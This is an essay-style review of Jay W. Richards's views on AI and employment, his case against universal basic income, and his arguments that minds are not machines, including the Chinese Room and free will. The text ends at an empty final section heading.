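# Jay W. Richards on AI, work and human distinctiveness

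## Who Jay Richards is and what he is arguing against

Jay W. Richards is an American philosopher and policy writer at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation in Washington. He argues that computers and robots will disrupt much work but won't make people redundant, because a machine is a different kind of thing from a person. He makes this case most fully in *The Human Advantage* (2018), a book for general readers. By then he had been arguing about machine minds for about sixteen years, and the book connects that debate to a newer one about jobs.

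### Career

Richards has a doctorate in philosophy and theology from Princeton Theological Seminary. The moderator of ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online question session about artificial intelligence, introduced him as a senior fellow and programme director at the Discovery Institute in Seattle. The institute promotes intelligent design, the view that a designing mind explains some features of life and the universe better than undirected natural processes do. Richards and the astronomer Guillermo Gonzalez were then finishing *The Privileged Planet* (2004), which applies that idea to the Earth's place in the cosmos.

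Richards later turned to economics. He directed the media arm of the Acton Institute, which makes a religious case for free markets, and wrote *Money, Greed, and God* (2009), a Christian defence of capitalism. He was at the business school of the Catholic University of America when *The Human Advantage* appeared. The Heritage Foundation hired him from there to work on abortion, marriage, religious liberty and civil society, according to its announcement, *Jay Richards, Ph.D., to Join Heritage as Senior Research Fellow* (2021). Those subjects did not include technology, but he wrote about AI again in a Heritage paper of June 2026. He is now Heritage's vice president for social and domestic policy and still a senior fellow at Discovery, according to his Heritage staff biography, *Jay W. Richards, PhD*.

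The publisher of *The Human Advantage* bills Richards as an economist, but his doctorate is in other subjects. In a late-2022 interview with Human Progress, a website that tracks improvements in living standards, he called himself a "shameless generalist". He explained that he had come to write about jobs after writing about machine consciousness and debating its best-known champion, and that the idea of machines replacing people seemed to him to combine philosophy, technology and economics.

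### Kurzweil and the question of machine minds

That champion was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur. In the fall of 1998, a session at technology writer George Gilder's Telecosm conference at Lake Tahoe discussed the ideas in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which came out the following year. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who works on intelligent design, moderated the session.

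In *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, Dembski (2021) reprints the summary he made of Kurzweil's claims at the time. Kurzweil claimed that within about thirty years people would be able to scan their brains, load the result onto a computer and go on living as programs. These virtual persons would store and process far more than a brain can, so they would soon take the lead in every part of society. People who declined to upload would become what Kurzweil called "pets" of the new intelligences. The uploaded would not have to die, as long as some hardware kept running the software.

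Richards thinks a story about the whole cosmos lies behind the forecast. He retold it in a podcast, excerpts of which appear in *Jay Richards* (2019) on Mind Matters, the news site of a Discovery Institute centre on AI. In this story, there was first only inorganic matter, then about four billion years of biological evolution, and now human beings are building successors that will continue evolution without biology. Richards grants Kurzweil that tools change the people who use them. Literate people, for example, tend to remember less than people in cultures without writing, and reading makes them short-sighted. But he thinks Kurzweil has slipped from a claim about technology into a claim about what people fundamentally are, and that nothing in the history of technology, in which people have made every machine, supports the second claim.

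Kurzweil was defending strong AI. Richards uses "strong AI" to mean a machine that is conscious and understands, and "weak AI" to mean software that performs tasks without a mind. His example of weak AI is a Google search. A program could outperform every human at every task it was given and still be weak AI in this sense, as long as it had no experience and understood nothing.

Richards traces the disagreement to materialism, the view that people, including their minds, are wholly physical. Dembski sketched its history in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (First Things, 1999), the essay he wrote after the Tahoe session. French Enlightenment writers such as Julien La Mettrie, who wrote *Man the Machine*, pictured people as gears and flowing fluids. Recent materialists such as Marvin Minsky and Daniel Dennett describe people in terms of nervous systems and computation. If a picture like these is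 right, a person is already a physical system that thinks, and it is hard to say why engineers could never build another. Richards accepts that inference, and said in the 2019 podcast that a materialist has "something to worry about". He doesn't share the worry because he believes that human beings are part matter and part spirit, and that everyone, including atheists, already treats people as free agents and so knows they are more than machines.

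The Tahoe session led to a book, *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong AI* (2002), which Richards edited. It contains essays by Kurzweil's critics and Kurzweil's responses. Dembski contributed a shortened version of his essay, and there are chapters by the biologist Michael Denton, the ecologist Thomas Ray and John Searle, the philosopher who coined the term "strong AI" for the view he was attacking. Searle held that brains produce consciousness by ordinary biology, with no spirit involved, and that running a program is not enough to produce it. One can therefore reject Kurzweil's view of machines without rejecting a physical account of the mind, so Richards's answer to the worry is one of at least two. In July 2002 he and Kurzweil met again in the ISCID chat, where they argued about free will.

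### The forecasts about jobs

The second dispute dates from the 2010s and is about technological unemployment, meaning lasting joblessness that results when machines do work that people used to do. John Maynard Keynes, the economist who made the phrase famous, used it for unemployment that arises when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. Unemployment in his sense might end once the new uses caught up. Richards denies only that machines will cause lasting unemployment. He expects whole industries to vanish quickly and regards that as a serious social problem.

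The best-known figure came from Frey and Osborne (2013) at Oxford, whose *The Future of Employment* put 47 percent of American employment at high risk of automation over an unspecified period of "perhaps a decade or two". Readers have repeated the figure far more often than the method behind it.

They began by labelling 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. For every occupation, they then took nine scores from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what different jobs involve. The scores covered abilities and conditions that engineers found hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and work in cramped spaces. They fitted a statistical model to the scores and labels of the 70 occupations and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high risk and employed 47 percent of workers. Another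 19 percent worked in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 percent in occupations below 0.3. The high-risk group included most drivers, office clerks and factory workers, along with a surprising share of sales, service and construction jobs. Managers, teachers and health workers were mostly in the low-risk group.

As a check, Frey and Osborne trained the model on half of their labels and had it predict the other half. It scored about 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This is evidence that their judgements were consistent with one another, but the test couldn't show whether they were correct, because nobody in 2013 could look up which occupations machines would eventually take over. Frey and Osborne therefore treated the labels as noisy guesses.

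Frey and Osborne also wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They looked only at the mix of jobs that existed in 2010, so their estimate excludes any occupation created later. Richards's economic argument is about those new occupations, so someone could accept the 47 percent figure and still agree with him that there will be plenty of work.

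Martin Ford, a former software entrepreneur, made the prediction that Frey and Osborne had declined to make. In *Rise of the Robots* (2015) he wrote that "machines themselves are turning into workers", and that the old line between labour and capital was blurring. On this view, a tractor makes a farmhand more productive, so the farmer still wants a farmhand, but a robot that does the whole job leaves the farmer with no reason to hire anyone. Ford also worried about customers. The reviewer in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Rise of the Robots’ and the threat of a jobless future* explained that each firm gains by cutting its wage bill, but people without wages can't buy what the robots make, so the economy loses the demand it depends on. Ford did not think education would help much, because he saw the job market as a pyramid with too little room at the top for everyone who might retrain.

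Ford's remedy was a guaranteed basic income, close to what most writers now call universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from government to everyone, regardless of work or income. Richards suspects that the remedy came before the argument. He told Human Progress that nearly everyone who writes about the rise of the robots seems to be discussing the future of technology but is really arguing for UBI. That may be true of some of them, but their motives don't affect whether Ford's argument about demand is sound.

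### The assumption he thinks both sides share

At the Dallas launch of the Discovery centre that publishes Mind Matters, Richards told the audience that he had summarised about twenty-five books of this kind from the previous three years, and that they came in a depressing version and a cheerful one. Mind Matters' *Jay Richards* quotes both. In each, half of all jobs disappear within five to twenty years. In the depressing version, many of the people who held them never work again, and the government has to support everybody. In the cheerful version, this is wonderful because robots will do the work and people can stop.

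Richards was struck by how little the two sides disagree about. Both assume that machines "are capable of replacing us". In the 2022 interview, he said that machines would have to be like people in the respects that matter to do this. In *The Human Advantage*, Richards (2018) says the greatest delusion of the age is that we "deny our own agency while attributing agency to the machines we create".

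Richards states the forecast more strongly than Frey and Osborne did. They described jobs as "at risk" from a technical point of view, over some unspecified number of years. In both of his versions, the jobs are gone by a specific date. Many popular books did make that prediction, so he isn't inventing an opponent, but it does not appear in the strongest research behind those books.

The word "replace" also poses a difficulty. The diagnosis fits Kurzweil, who thought that a program could be a person, but it fits the job forecasters much less well. Ford's argument requires only that a machine can produce the same output for less than a worker costs, and the machine does not have to resemble the worker in any deeper way. Frey and Osborne mention that self-service technology had already taken over much of the work of cashiers. Shops with self-checkout tills need fewer cashiers, even though nobody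 thinks the tills have an inner life.

Richards knows this, or at least implies it. In Dallas, his rule of thumb was that "anything that can get automated will get automated." He told Human Progress that machines replace ways in which people do things, and that this gives no reason to think they will replace people. His disagreement with Ford is therefore narrower than the talk of a shared delusion suggests. Both agree that machines will take over tasks, including entire occupations, but they disagree about whether the people who did them will find something else that others want to pay for.

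### Two parts to the reply

His answer to that question draws on both economics and philosophy, and he usually presents them together. In the Acton Institute's summary of one of his talks, he argues that forecasts of mass job loss rest more on bad philosophy than on solid evidence, and that they ignore basic lessons of history and economics. The King's College's *Will Machines Replace Us?* reports a lecture he gave at a New York college in November 2019. He began with the philosophy, arguing that machines could replace humans only if humans were no different from machines. He then turned to farming, which once employed nearly all Americans and now employs very few, without leaving the rest out of work.

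Richards's economic argument is that there is no fixed amount of work for machines to use up. Economists call the belief that there is one the lump of labour fallacy. His philosophical argument is that people are free, conscious agents and machines are not. He emphasizes what he calls creative freedom, people's ability to train and restrain themselves so that they can make something meaningful that they could not have made before. He traces this ability to the Jewish and Christian teaching that human beings bear the image of God, which he takes to include God's power to create.

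The two parts depend on each other more than their order here suggests. Displaced workers have moved into new jobs in the past, but Ford's point is that earlier machines left them other jobs to move into. If the next machines can also do the new jobs, the history of farm work is less reassuring. Richards therefore needs there to be valuable work that only a free and conscious agent can do. Proving that machines have no minds would not be enough, because customers may be content with what a mindless machine produces.

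His view of where such work might lie is surprisingly close to the Oxford study's. The occupations that Frey and Osborne rated safest scored high on originality, persuasion and caring for others. The Catholic University of America, presenting *The Human Advantage* on its business school's website, lists creativity, resilience and empathy as the most human of skills. But Frey and Osborne called creative and social intelligence "engineering bottlenecks" and allowed that computers might in the long run fully substitute even for scientists and engineers. Richards thinks no amount of engineering will get a machine past those bottlenecks.

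## Why he expects no mass unemployment

In *Rise of the Robots*, an article named after the Martin Ford book it attacks, Richards (2018) says that firms produce things to create value for customers, not to create jobs. A firm buys a machine to get more output from less input, as when one forklift does the lifting of a dozen men. The forklift driver produces more than before and so earns more. The product also costs less to make, so its price falls and its buyers have money left over. They spend that money on other things, including things nobody sold before, and entrepreneurs hire workers to supply them. Richards expects many of the new jobs to come from the same technology that destroyed the old ones.

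Richards thinks people who predict mass joblessness commit the lump of labour fallacy and so overlook the later steps. He told Human Progress that if their argument were good, it would also have been good when someone invented the wheel.

Richards uses food as an example of how spending moves. Mind Matters' *Is the future of jobs over?* (2018) quotes a passage from *The Human Advantage* in which he says that once machines had made food cheap, people began paying extra for organic vegetables, free-range chickens, small-batch whiskey and beer from tiny breweries. Most people no longer have to farm, but some now make a living from old-fashioned farming because customers like it for moral and aesthetic reasons.

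Richards admits in Mind Matters' *Technology Kills Jobs, Creates New Ones* that he can't prove what the future jobs will be, since they don't exist yet. In *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea* (2026), he accuses the pessimists of a "failure of imagination" for concluding that there won't be any. Being unable to picture future jobs isn't evidence for or against them, so he relies heavily on history.

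### Farming and bank tellers

Richards says that about 95 percent of Americans lived and worked on farms in 1776 and fewer than 2 percent do now. Someone who knew this in advance might have expected nearly everyone to end up unemployed. Instead, people moved into other jobs, most of which hadn't existed in 1776, and became much richer. He adds that the population is now ten times larger, but it has actually grown more than a hundredfold, from about 2.5 million to about 340 million, which makes his point stronger.

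Richards is right about the share of Americans who work on farms today. A US Department of Agriculture note, *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment* (Kassel 2023), put on-farm jobs at 1.2 percent of American employment in 2022. For 1900, Richards used to say about half and now says 41 percent, while USDA (2012) gives 38.8 percent of labour.

The figure for the founding is probably too high. Ohio State University's *The History of American Agriculture*, which summarises a USDA history, puts farmers at 90 percent of the workforce in 1790. But Weiss (1992), in *U. S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860*, estimated the farm share in 1800 at 74.4 percent, against 83.3 percent in an older series by the economist Stanley Lebergott. The estimates differ partly because Lebergott assumed that close to nine in ten enslaved people in the countryside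 worked in farming, while Weiss used county records to put the share nearer three in four. In Weiss's series the farm share fell by seven points over the next forty years, so a fall of twenty points between 1776 and 1800 looks unlikely. An exact comparison is impossible because Richards sometimes counts people living on farms and sometimes people working on them.

His argument doesn't depend on the difference. Farming's share of the workforce fell from three-quarters to about one percent without lasting mass unemployment, which is enough to show that an economy has no fixed amount of work. The example is less helpful for understanding how workers adjust, because the shift took generations and many farmers never had to change occupation themselves. As Mind Matters notes, it was the farmers' children who went into industry.

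Bank tellers are a more recent case, though Richards has used it in two ways. In 2018 he listed cash machines among the inventions that replace workers, and in 2026 among those that people wrongly expected to cause mass joblessness. The history fits the second use better. According to City Journal's *The Mother of All Disruptions*, the economist James Bessen found that the number of tellers rose in the three decades after cash machines appeared. The machines and looser banking rules helped banks open more branches, and tellers moved into sales and customer service. But tellers kept their jobs because the machines could do only part of their work.

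### The 1964 letter to President Johnson

Richards also points to a letter in which the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of activists, professors and technologists, warned President Lyndon Johnson of "a separate nation of the poor, the unskilled, the jobless". The committee sent it on March 22, 1964, with a memorandum about the three revolutions in automation, nuclear weapons and human rights. Modern Age, a conservative journal, quotes the committee's main demand, that society guarantee every individual "an adequate income as a matter of right".

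The mass joblessness did not come, and by 1966 American unemployment was below 4 percent. Richards also says that the letter worked, because Johnson "promptly launched" the War on Poverty. The letter cannot have prompted it, because Johnson (1964) had declared that war in his *State of the Union* address on January 8, more than ten weeks before the committee wrote. Also before the letter, on March 9, Johnson (1964) proposed a national commission on automation in *Letter to the President of the Senate*. He wrote that technology creates new industries and jobs, and that government should keep it from imposing too much hardship on individual workers. His January address had also recommended money for retraining the unemployed. That is much closer to what Richards recommends today than to what the committee wanted.

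The committee's mistake is some reason to distrust similar warnings, but the computers of the 1960s could do very few of the jobs that people later took.

### If machines can do the new jobs too

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each earning $100 a day, and 40 of them grow food. Then a machine lets 20 people grow the same amount. Leaving aside the cost of the machine, food now costs $2,000 a day less to produce, and the other 20 have lost a total of $2,000 a day in wages. If food prices fall and buyers spend the savings on childcare and furniture, there is enough money to hire all 20 again at their old pay. If the food companies instead keep the savings and spend nothing, there isn't enough. This is a version of Ford's worry about customers.

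So the 20 find work if demand for other things grows and machines can't do the new tasks more cheaply than people. In the history of farming, the second condition held automatically because tractors can't do other jobs, such as looking after children.

Suppose that condition doesn't hold, and a machine that costs $5 an hour can make 10 units of the new product in that time, while a person can make 2. The machine makes each unit for 50 cents. No employer will pay a person more than that per unit, so competition caps the person's pay at $1 an hour. The amount of work still isn't fixed, and the person may well have a job, but the pay won't cover the rent unless rents have fallen too. The cap would be higher if machines were scarce. If firms competing for them bid the price up to $50 an hour, a person could earn up to $10 an hour.

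Richards argues in Mind Matters' *Universal Basic Income?* (2019) that people will concentrate on their "comparative advantage" over machines. Economists use this term for whatever a person is relatively best at, even if someone else is better at everything. People will have a comparative advantage in that sense however good machines become, but the work may pay only $1 an hour. In an interview on Biola University's podcast Think Biblically, Richards explained the term differently, as the things that people "can do uniquely". The claim that people can do things machines can't is much stronger, and the economics of comparative advantage can't establish it. Richards defends it with his arguments about minds.

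*Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, puts the problem more generally. It treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines, depending on which can do it more cheaply. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour. It also lowers costs, so firms expand and need more of the tasks that people still do, much as Richards describes. And the economy keeps producing new tasks, some of which people do better than machines. The model does not guarantee that this expansion and the new tasks will outweigh the loss of work to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the United States new tasks roughly made up for automation between 1947 and 1987. Over the next thirty years, automation took tasks from workers faster and new ones appeared more slowly.

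Past recoveries therefore show that new work for people can arrive in time, but not whether it will next time. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) want governments to encourage technology that creates such work. According to The Hamilton Project, the policy group that published their paper, leading firms currently see more profit in automating expertise than in creating new tasks for workers.

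An optimist can accept all this and still expect plenty of jobs. *The End of Work*, from the free-market think tank AEI, considers a world with humanoid robots that are near-perfect substitutes for workers of every kind. It argues that there would still be jobs, because people tend to want more human contact as they get richer, and they already pay for live music and personal trainers when recordings and apps are cheaper. Richards similarly told Human Progress that he might value handmade shoes even if he could buy machine-made ones. This may be his best economic argument, because it depends on what customers like and would hold even if machines turned out to have minds. But it's hard to know how many people could make a living this way, and their customers would need a source of income too.

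### The evidence by late 2026

Mass unemployment has not arrived. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) put the American unemployment rate at 4.0 percent in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had shrunk by 6,000. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimated that data centres had pushed construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend. Richards would predict that the new technology would create jobs like these, though many will end when the buildings are finished.

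The layoff count could be too high, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. It could also miss most of the effect, because a company that stops hiring beginners doesn't lay anyone off. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found signs of this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers, to compare occupations that were more and less exposed to AI. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to the least exposed. The fall remained after they allowed for shocks that hit whole companies. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall in the same way. This wasn't an experiment, so other changes since 2022, such as higher interest rates and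 the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology, may explain part of the gap.

Executives report smaller effects so far. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Don't Panic* (2026), a sceptic's guide to such forecasts, cites a gloomier one from 2023, in which the World Economic Forum expected automation to destroy 83 million jobs worldwide by 2027 and create 69 million, a net loss equal to 2 percent of the global workforce.

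All this favours Richards over anyone who expected mass joblessness by now. But the unemployment rate is a narrow measure. It counts only people who have no job and have recently looked for one, so it leaves out people who have given up looking and graduates who stay at university because nobody is hiring. An illustrator who now delivers food counts as employed, and so would the worker on $1 an hour. Even with unemployment at 4.0 percent, pay could be falling in some occupations and prospects could be poor for people starting out.

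### Fast disruption and the five virtues

Richards acknowledges that the change could be painful. In both 2018 and 2019 he wrote that half of existing jobs might disappear in the next few decades, which is close to the forecasts he criticises. He thinks the real danger is the speed of change. He told Human Progress that within his lifetime his family's music had gone from vinyl records through 8-track tapes, cassettes, CDs and downloads to streaming, and that the 8-track industry had vanished. He added that hearing there will be more jobs in two years is little help to a worker who can't pay the mortgage. On Think Biblically he worried particularly about long-haul truckers, many of whom have never done any other work.

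By 2026 he was treating this as a matter for policy. In *Technology and the Human Person*, Swanson and Richards (2026) expect "wrenching changes" and admit that conservatives did poorly at anticipating the harm that globalisation did to some workers and towns. They still find it more plausible that work will change radically than that people will become obsolete. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) argues that governments should start preparing before it is clear which view of AI and jobs is correct. Richards's worry about speed is a good reason to agree. If the shift takes years rather than generations, workers who lose their jobs will have to move to new work themselves and can't leave that to their children, as many farmers did.

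*The Human Advantage* is mostly for those workers. Richards describes five features of what he calls the information economy and recommends a virtue for dealing with each. The King's College lists the features and virtues in matching order.

| Feature of the economy | Virtue | What he means by the virtue |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Courage | Being willing to act when one might fail |
| Exponential growth | Antifragility | Improving through setbacks, as muscles grow back stronger after hard exercise |
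| Digitalization | Altruism | Attending to what others need, including paying customers |
| Hyper-connectivity | Collaboration | Having the humility and flexibility to learn from others and help them |
| Ever more information | Creative freedom | Training and restraining oneself in order to make something new |

Digitalization and altruism are the loosest match. Richards points out that a digital good such as a song file, unlike a banana, is still there for the next customer after someone buys it. His point about altruism is that a barista has to consider what other people want, even if he took the job only to pay the rent, but this was just as true when everything for sale was physical.

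Richards advises people to combine a broad liberal arts education with a technical skill or two, and to expect five or six different careers. He thinks people who manage others well will be in demand and are harder to replace than some coders.

These habits probably help a person find work, but they don't determine how much work there will be. A brave and adaptable applicant may simply get the job that someone else would have had. Richards could answer that creative people also start businesses and hire others, but those businesses, like any other, can choose between people and machines. Two reviewers who liked the book didn't ask whether a machine without any virtues might still do the new jobs. The Acton Institute's *Book review, 'The Human Advantage' by Jay W. Richards* agreed with him that machines will never have the five virtues and complained mainly that his topical examples would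 date. Jacob Bruggeman predicted that critics would object to leaving millions of people's livelihoods to the market.

### The argument over universal basic income

Richards attacks UBI in much of a late chapter, and he returned to the subject in a May 2026 article after Elon Musk called for a "universal high income" to deal with unemployment caused by AI. His first objection is that the unemployment won't happen. He writes that the lump of labour fallacy underlies every call for UBI, but in the same article he discusses a plan that doesn't depend on it. The political scientist Charles Murray proposes giving people $13,000 a year in place of Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid and all means-tested welfare. Someone could support that plan as a simpler welfare state without expecting robots to take jobs.

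Richards also objects to the cost of a universal basic income (UBI). The entrepreneur Andrew Yang, who ran for president on UBI, proposed $1,000 a month for every American adult, which would cost about $3 trillion a year. Richards accepts that Murray's version would cost less than current programmes, but he expects the federal government to keep those programmes and add a UBI on top.

His main objection to universal basic income (UBI) is moral. He says it would pay people not to work, when work is a large part of what makes them happy, and would discourage them from moving into new jobs when they most need to. He thinks a disciplined person might spend the money on school or a small business, but someone struggling with addiction would more likely sink further into idleness.

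The best reply to Richards's complaint about incentives is that a UBI goes to everyone, as he told Human Progress, so people who take a job keep the whole payment and no one is paid not to work. Means-tested welfare comes closer to paying people not to work, since recipients lose benefits as their earnings rise. In his 2019 essay, Richards instead described UBI as an income for employable people who choose not to work, and his complaint fits that scheme much better.

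He could fall back on a weaker claim, that people with more money choose to work somewhat less and that the taxes needed to fund a UBI would make work pay less. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence for the first part. It reports on a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The first group worked between one and two hours less a week than the second, which is a real reduction but far from mass idleness. Richards reasonably considers short trials a poor guide to a permanent national policy, but then they can't confirm his fears either.

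Some supporters of a guaranteed income share his concern for dignity. America, a Jesuit magazine, quotes Martin Luther King Jr. arguing that people flourish when they control their own lives, can count on a stable income and have the means to improve themselves. Richards would rather government encourage retraining and new businesses while families and churches support people through the change. But a trucker who spends a year retraining still has a mortgage, and a basic income would help pay it.

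## His arguments that minds are not machines

Richards's economic argument works only if people still have something to sell that machines can't supply more cheaply. He thinks they will, because people are free and conscious and machines are neither. He has defended that view since 2002, sometimes with secular arguments and sometimes with Christian theology.

### Freedom

In ISCID's 2002 online chat with Kurzweil, most of the questions were about intelligence and consciousness, and Richards suggested talking about freedom instead. He said an action might be determined by earlier events, random, or free. A computer follows its program, perhaps with some random numbers added, so he could easily imagine one behaving in a determined or random way, but he found it very hard to see how one could be free.

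He admitted that it's also hard to see how people can be free. But they experience their freedom directly, he said, and are surer of it than they could be of any theory that rules it out. If a theory in physics, biology or psychology makes freedom impossible, "so much the worse for that theory". He added that even determinists assume people are free whenever they blame someone.

A participant called Sulu objected that Richards might be describing something a determined creature could have too. Someone wants to move her hand, sees it move and concludes that she is in control, even though earlier events fixed what she would want. Compatibilists think this kind of freedom is enough. They hold that a choice can be both free and determined, as long as it comes from the person's own desires and nobody forces it. Richards replied that he meant more than this. He was talking about libertarian freedom,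 the power to choose between alternatives when nothing beforehand settles the choice. (It has nothing to do with libertarian politics.)

That reply greatly weakens his appeal to experience. Someone choosing soup over salad may feel that nothing is forcing her, but that isn't the same as feeling that her choice has no prior cause. Most of what happens in a brain never reaches awareness, and a choice with unnoticed causes would presumably feel just like a choice with no causes. Experience can make Richards certain that he chooses, but not that nothing settled the choice, and he needs that second claim to show that people have something a determined computer lacks.

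Kurzweil agreed that he seemed to himself to have free will, but said that this was "only apparent to myself". Nobody else can detect it, he argued, so nobody could tell him from a very accurate simulation. The computing pioneer Alan Turing (1950) had argued similarly that anyone who refuses to believe that a machine thinks without being that machine should also doubt that other people think. In practice, Turing wrote, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

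Richards granted that there may be no checklist for telling a free agent from a good simulation, but he suggested that people have an intuition that, when it works properly, lets them recognise a free agent directly. This fairly describes how people treat one another, but the intuition goes wrong too easily to be much use with machines. Richards himself complains that people attribute agency to the machines they make. The King's College, in its report on his 2019 lecture, mentions that audiences adore the film robot WALL-E. If a cartoon can trigger the intuition, people need another way to tell when it is working properly.

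He left open the possibility of a free machine. If people in, say, 2059 had good reason to think an AI was exercising freedom, he said, they would have good reason to infer that it was really intelligent. In that case, he would conclude that there was more to the AI than determinism and randomness. By late 2022 he sounded less open to the idea. He told Human Progress that AI is "almost all marketing hype" and that "statistical algorithms" would be a better name.

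### The ice cream sundae

Richards meant his 2018 argument to be short enough to memorise, for use on an office mate who worries about killer computers or denies free will. In Mind Matters' *A Short Argument Against the Materialist Account of the Mind*, he asks the reader to picture eating a chocolate ice cream sundae while a doctor scans her brain. He assumes five things:

1. The reader is a person, with a first-person perspective.
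2. She has thoughts.
3. He asked her to think about eating the sundae.
4. She freely chose to do it.
5. Her thoughts caused something to happen in her brain, and perhaps elsewhere in her body.

Richards says a materialist has to hold that thoughts are identical to brain states, that brain states determine thoughts, or that there are no thoughts. He claims that each option makes most or all of the five assumptions false. He argues that people know these assumptions more directly than they could know the premises of any argument for materialism, and concludes that nobody can have a good reason to be a materialist. He also argues that the reader's thought about a sundae can't be the pattern in the reader's brain, because the pattern isn't about anything. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality."

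Richards has a strong case against anyone who denies that there are thoughts, but few materialists do. Many more accept some version of mind-brain identity theory, on which thinking about a sundae is a state of the brain. An identity theorist can accept all five assumptions except perhaps the one about free choice. On this theory, thoughts exist even though they are brain states, just as water exists even though it is H2O. Thoughts also cause things to happen in the brain, since one brain state can cause another. The reader knows her own thoughts directly, but this doesn't show that they aren't brain states. People recognized water for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was made of, and she may likewise know that she is thinking without knowing what thinking is made of.

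Richards does better against materialists who say that brain states determine thoughts without being identical to them. The brain state already seems enough to produce whatever happens next, so the thought seems to cause nothing. Philosophers have argued about this problem for decades, and one response is to return to identity theory. Richards has a similar problem, because he has to explain how a thought that isn't physical can move anything in a brain. He admits that nobody really knows how thoughts relate to the brain.

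A compatibilist would ask what "freely" means in the fourth assumption. If it means that the reader did what she wanted without being forced, the assumption is common sense, but it could be true even if her brain determined her choice. If it means libertarian freedom, the assumption is incompatible with determinism, but it is also a disputed philosophical claim. Richards needs an assumption that is both obvious and incompatible with determinism, and it isn't clear that he has one.

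His point about intentionality assumes what he needs to prove, since a materialist will say that some brain patterns are about things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several attempts to explain how. Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan all held, roughly, that a state in a brain or computer represents kiwis if it has the right causal connection to kiwis. Dretske thought the state also needed the right history of natural selection or learning, so he would have said that an exact copy of a living person, created by chance when lightning struck a swamp, had no beliefs.

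The sundae is a hard case for these theories because an imaginary sundae can't have caused the thought. Their defenders have to trace the thought back to sundaes the reader has come across before, or build it out of simpler thoughts about chocolate and ice cream. No theory of this kind has won general acceptance, and Richards could fairly say that nobody has yet explained intentionality in physical terms. That is some reason to doubt materialism, but Richards made the stronger claim that there could be no good reason to believe it.

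### The Chinese Room

In the same essay, Richards says that he still finds John Searle's Chinese Room persuasive, despite decades of attempts to refute it. In this thought experiment, published in 1980, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back other shapes, which are good answers. The people outside think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand any Chinese.

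A computer running the same program would do only what Searle does in the room, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Programs work by syntax, which is the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them. Minds also have semantics, or meaning, and Searle thought syntax alone could never produce it. Richards (2026) applied this argument to large language models in *Pope Leo's Message in 'Magnifica Humanitas' Is One We All Need to Hear*. He wrote that they can simulate intelligence in their outputs but don't grasp what anything means.

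Searle called the systems reply perhaps the most common answer to his argument. On this view, the man in the room is only one part, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Kurzweil took this view in 2002 and dismissed the man as a mere implementer. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger meant.

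The philosopher David Cole doubts that this settles the matter. If someone asks in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?", the answer won't describe Searle's breakfast or draw on any of his memories. Cole argues that if anyone understands Chinese, it is a second mind created by the running program, so we can't infer anything about it from Searle's ignorance of the language. A second mind sounds far-fetched, but so does memorising enough rules to chat in a language one doesn't know, and intuitions about such a strange case are weak evidence.

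Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models have made Searle's thought experiment outdated. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, in effect a position on a map with thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". The model, not a programmer, builds this map during training by adjusting itself after wrong answers, and models that also handle images can connect the word "apple" to a picture of one. Richards wrote that computers use rules and symbols "that we provide", which describes the programs of 1980 better than it describes language models. But a man with enough time and paper could also work through a language model's arithmetic by hand without learning what an apple is. Searle's argument and the systems reply therefore both apply to language models about as well as they did to older programs.

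Even if Searle was right, it doesn't follow that the mind is immaterial. Searle thought that brains cause minds, and he counted brains as machines that think, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. His view looks much like one that Richards rejects in the sundae argument, that brain states determine thoughts. If the sundae argument is sound, Searle was wrong about people, even if he was right about computers. If brains produce minds by their biology, engineers might one day build something else that does the same.

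### The image of God

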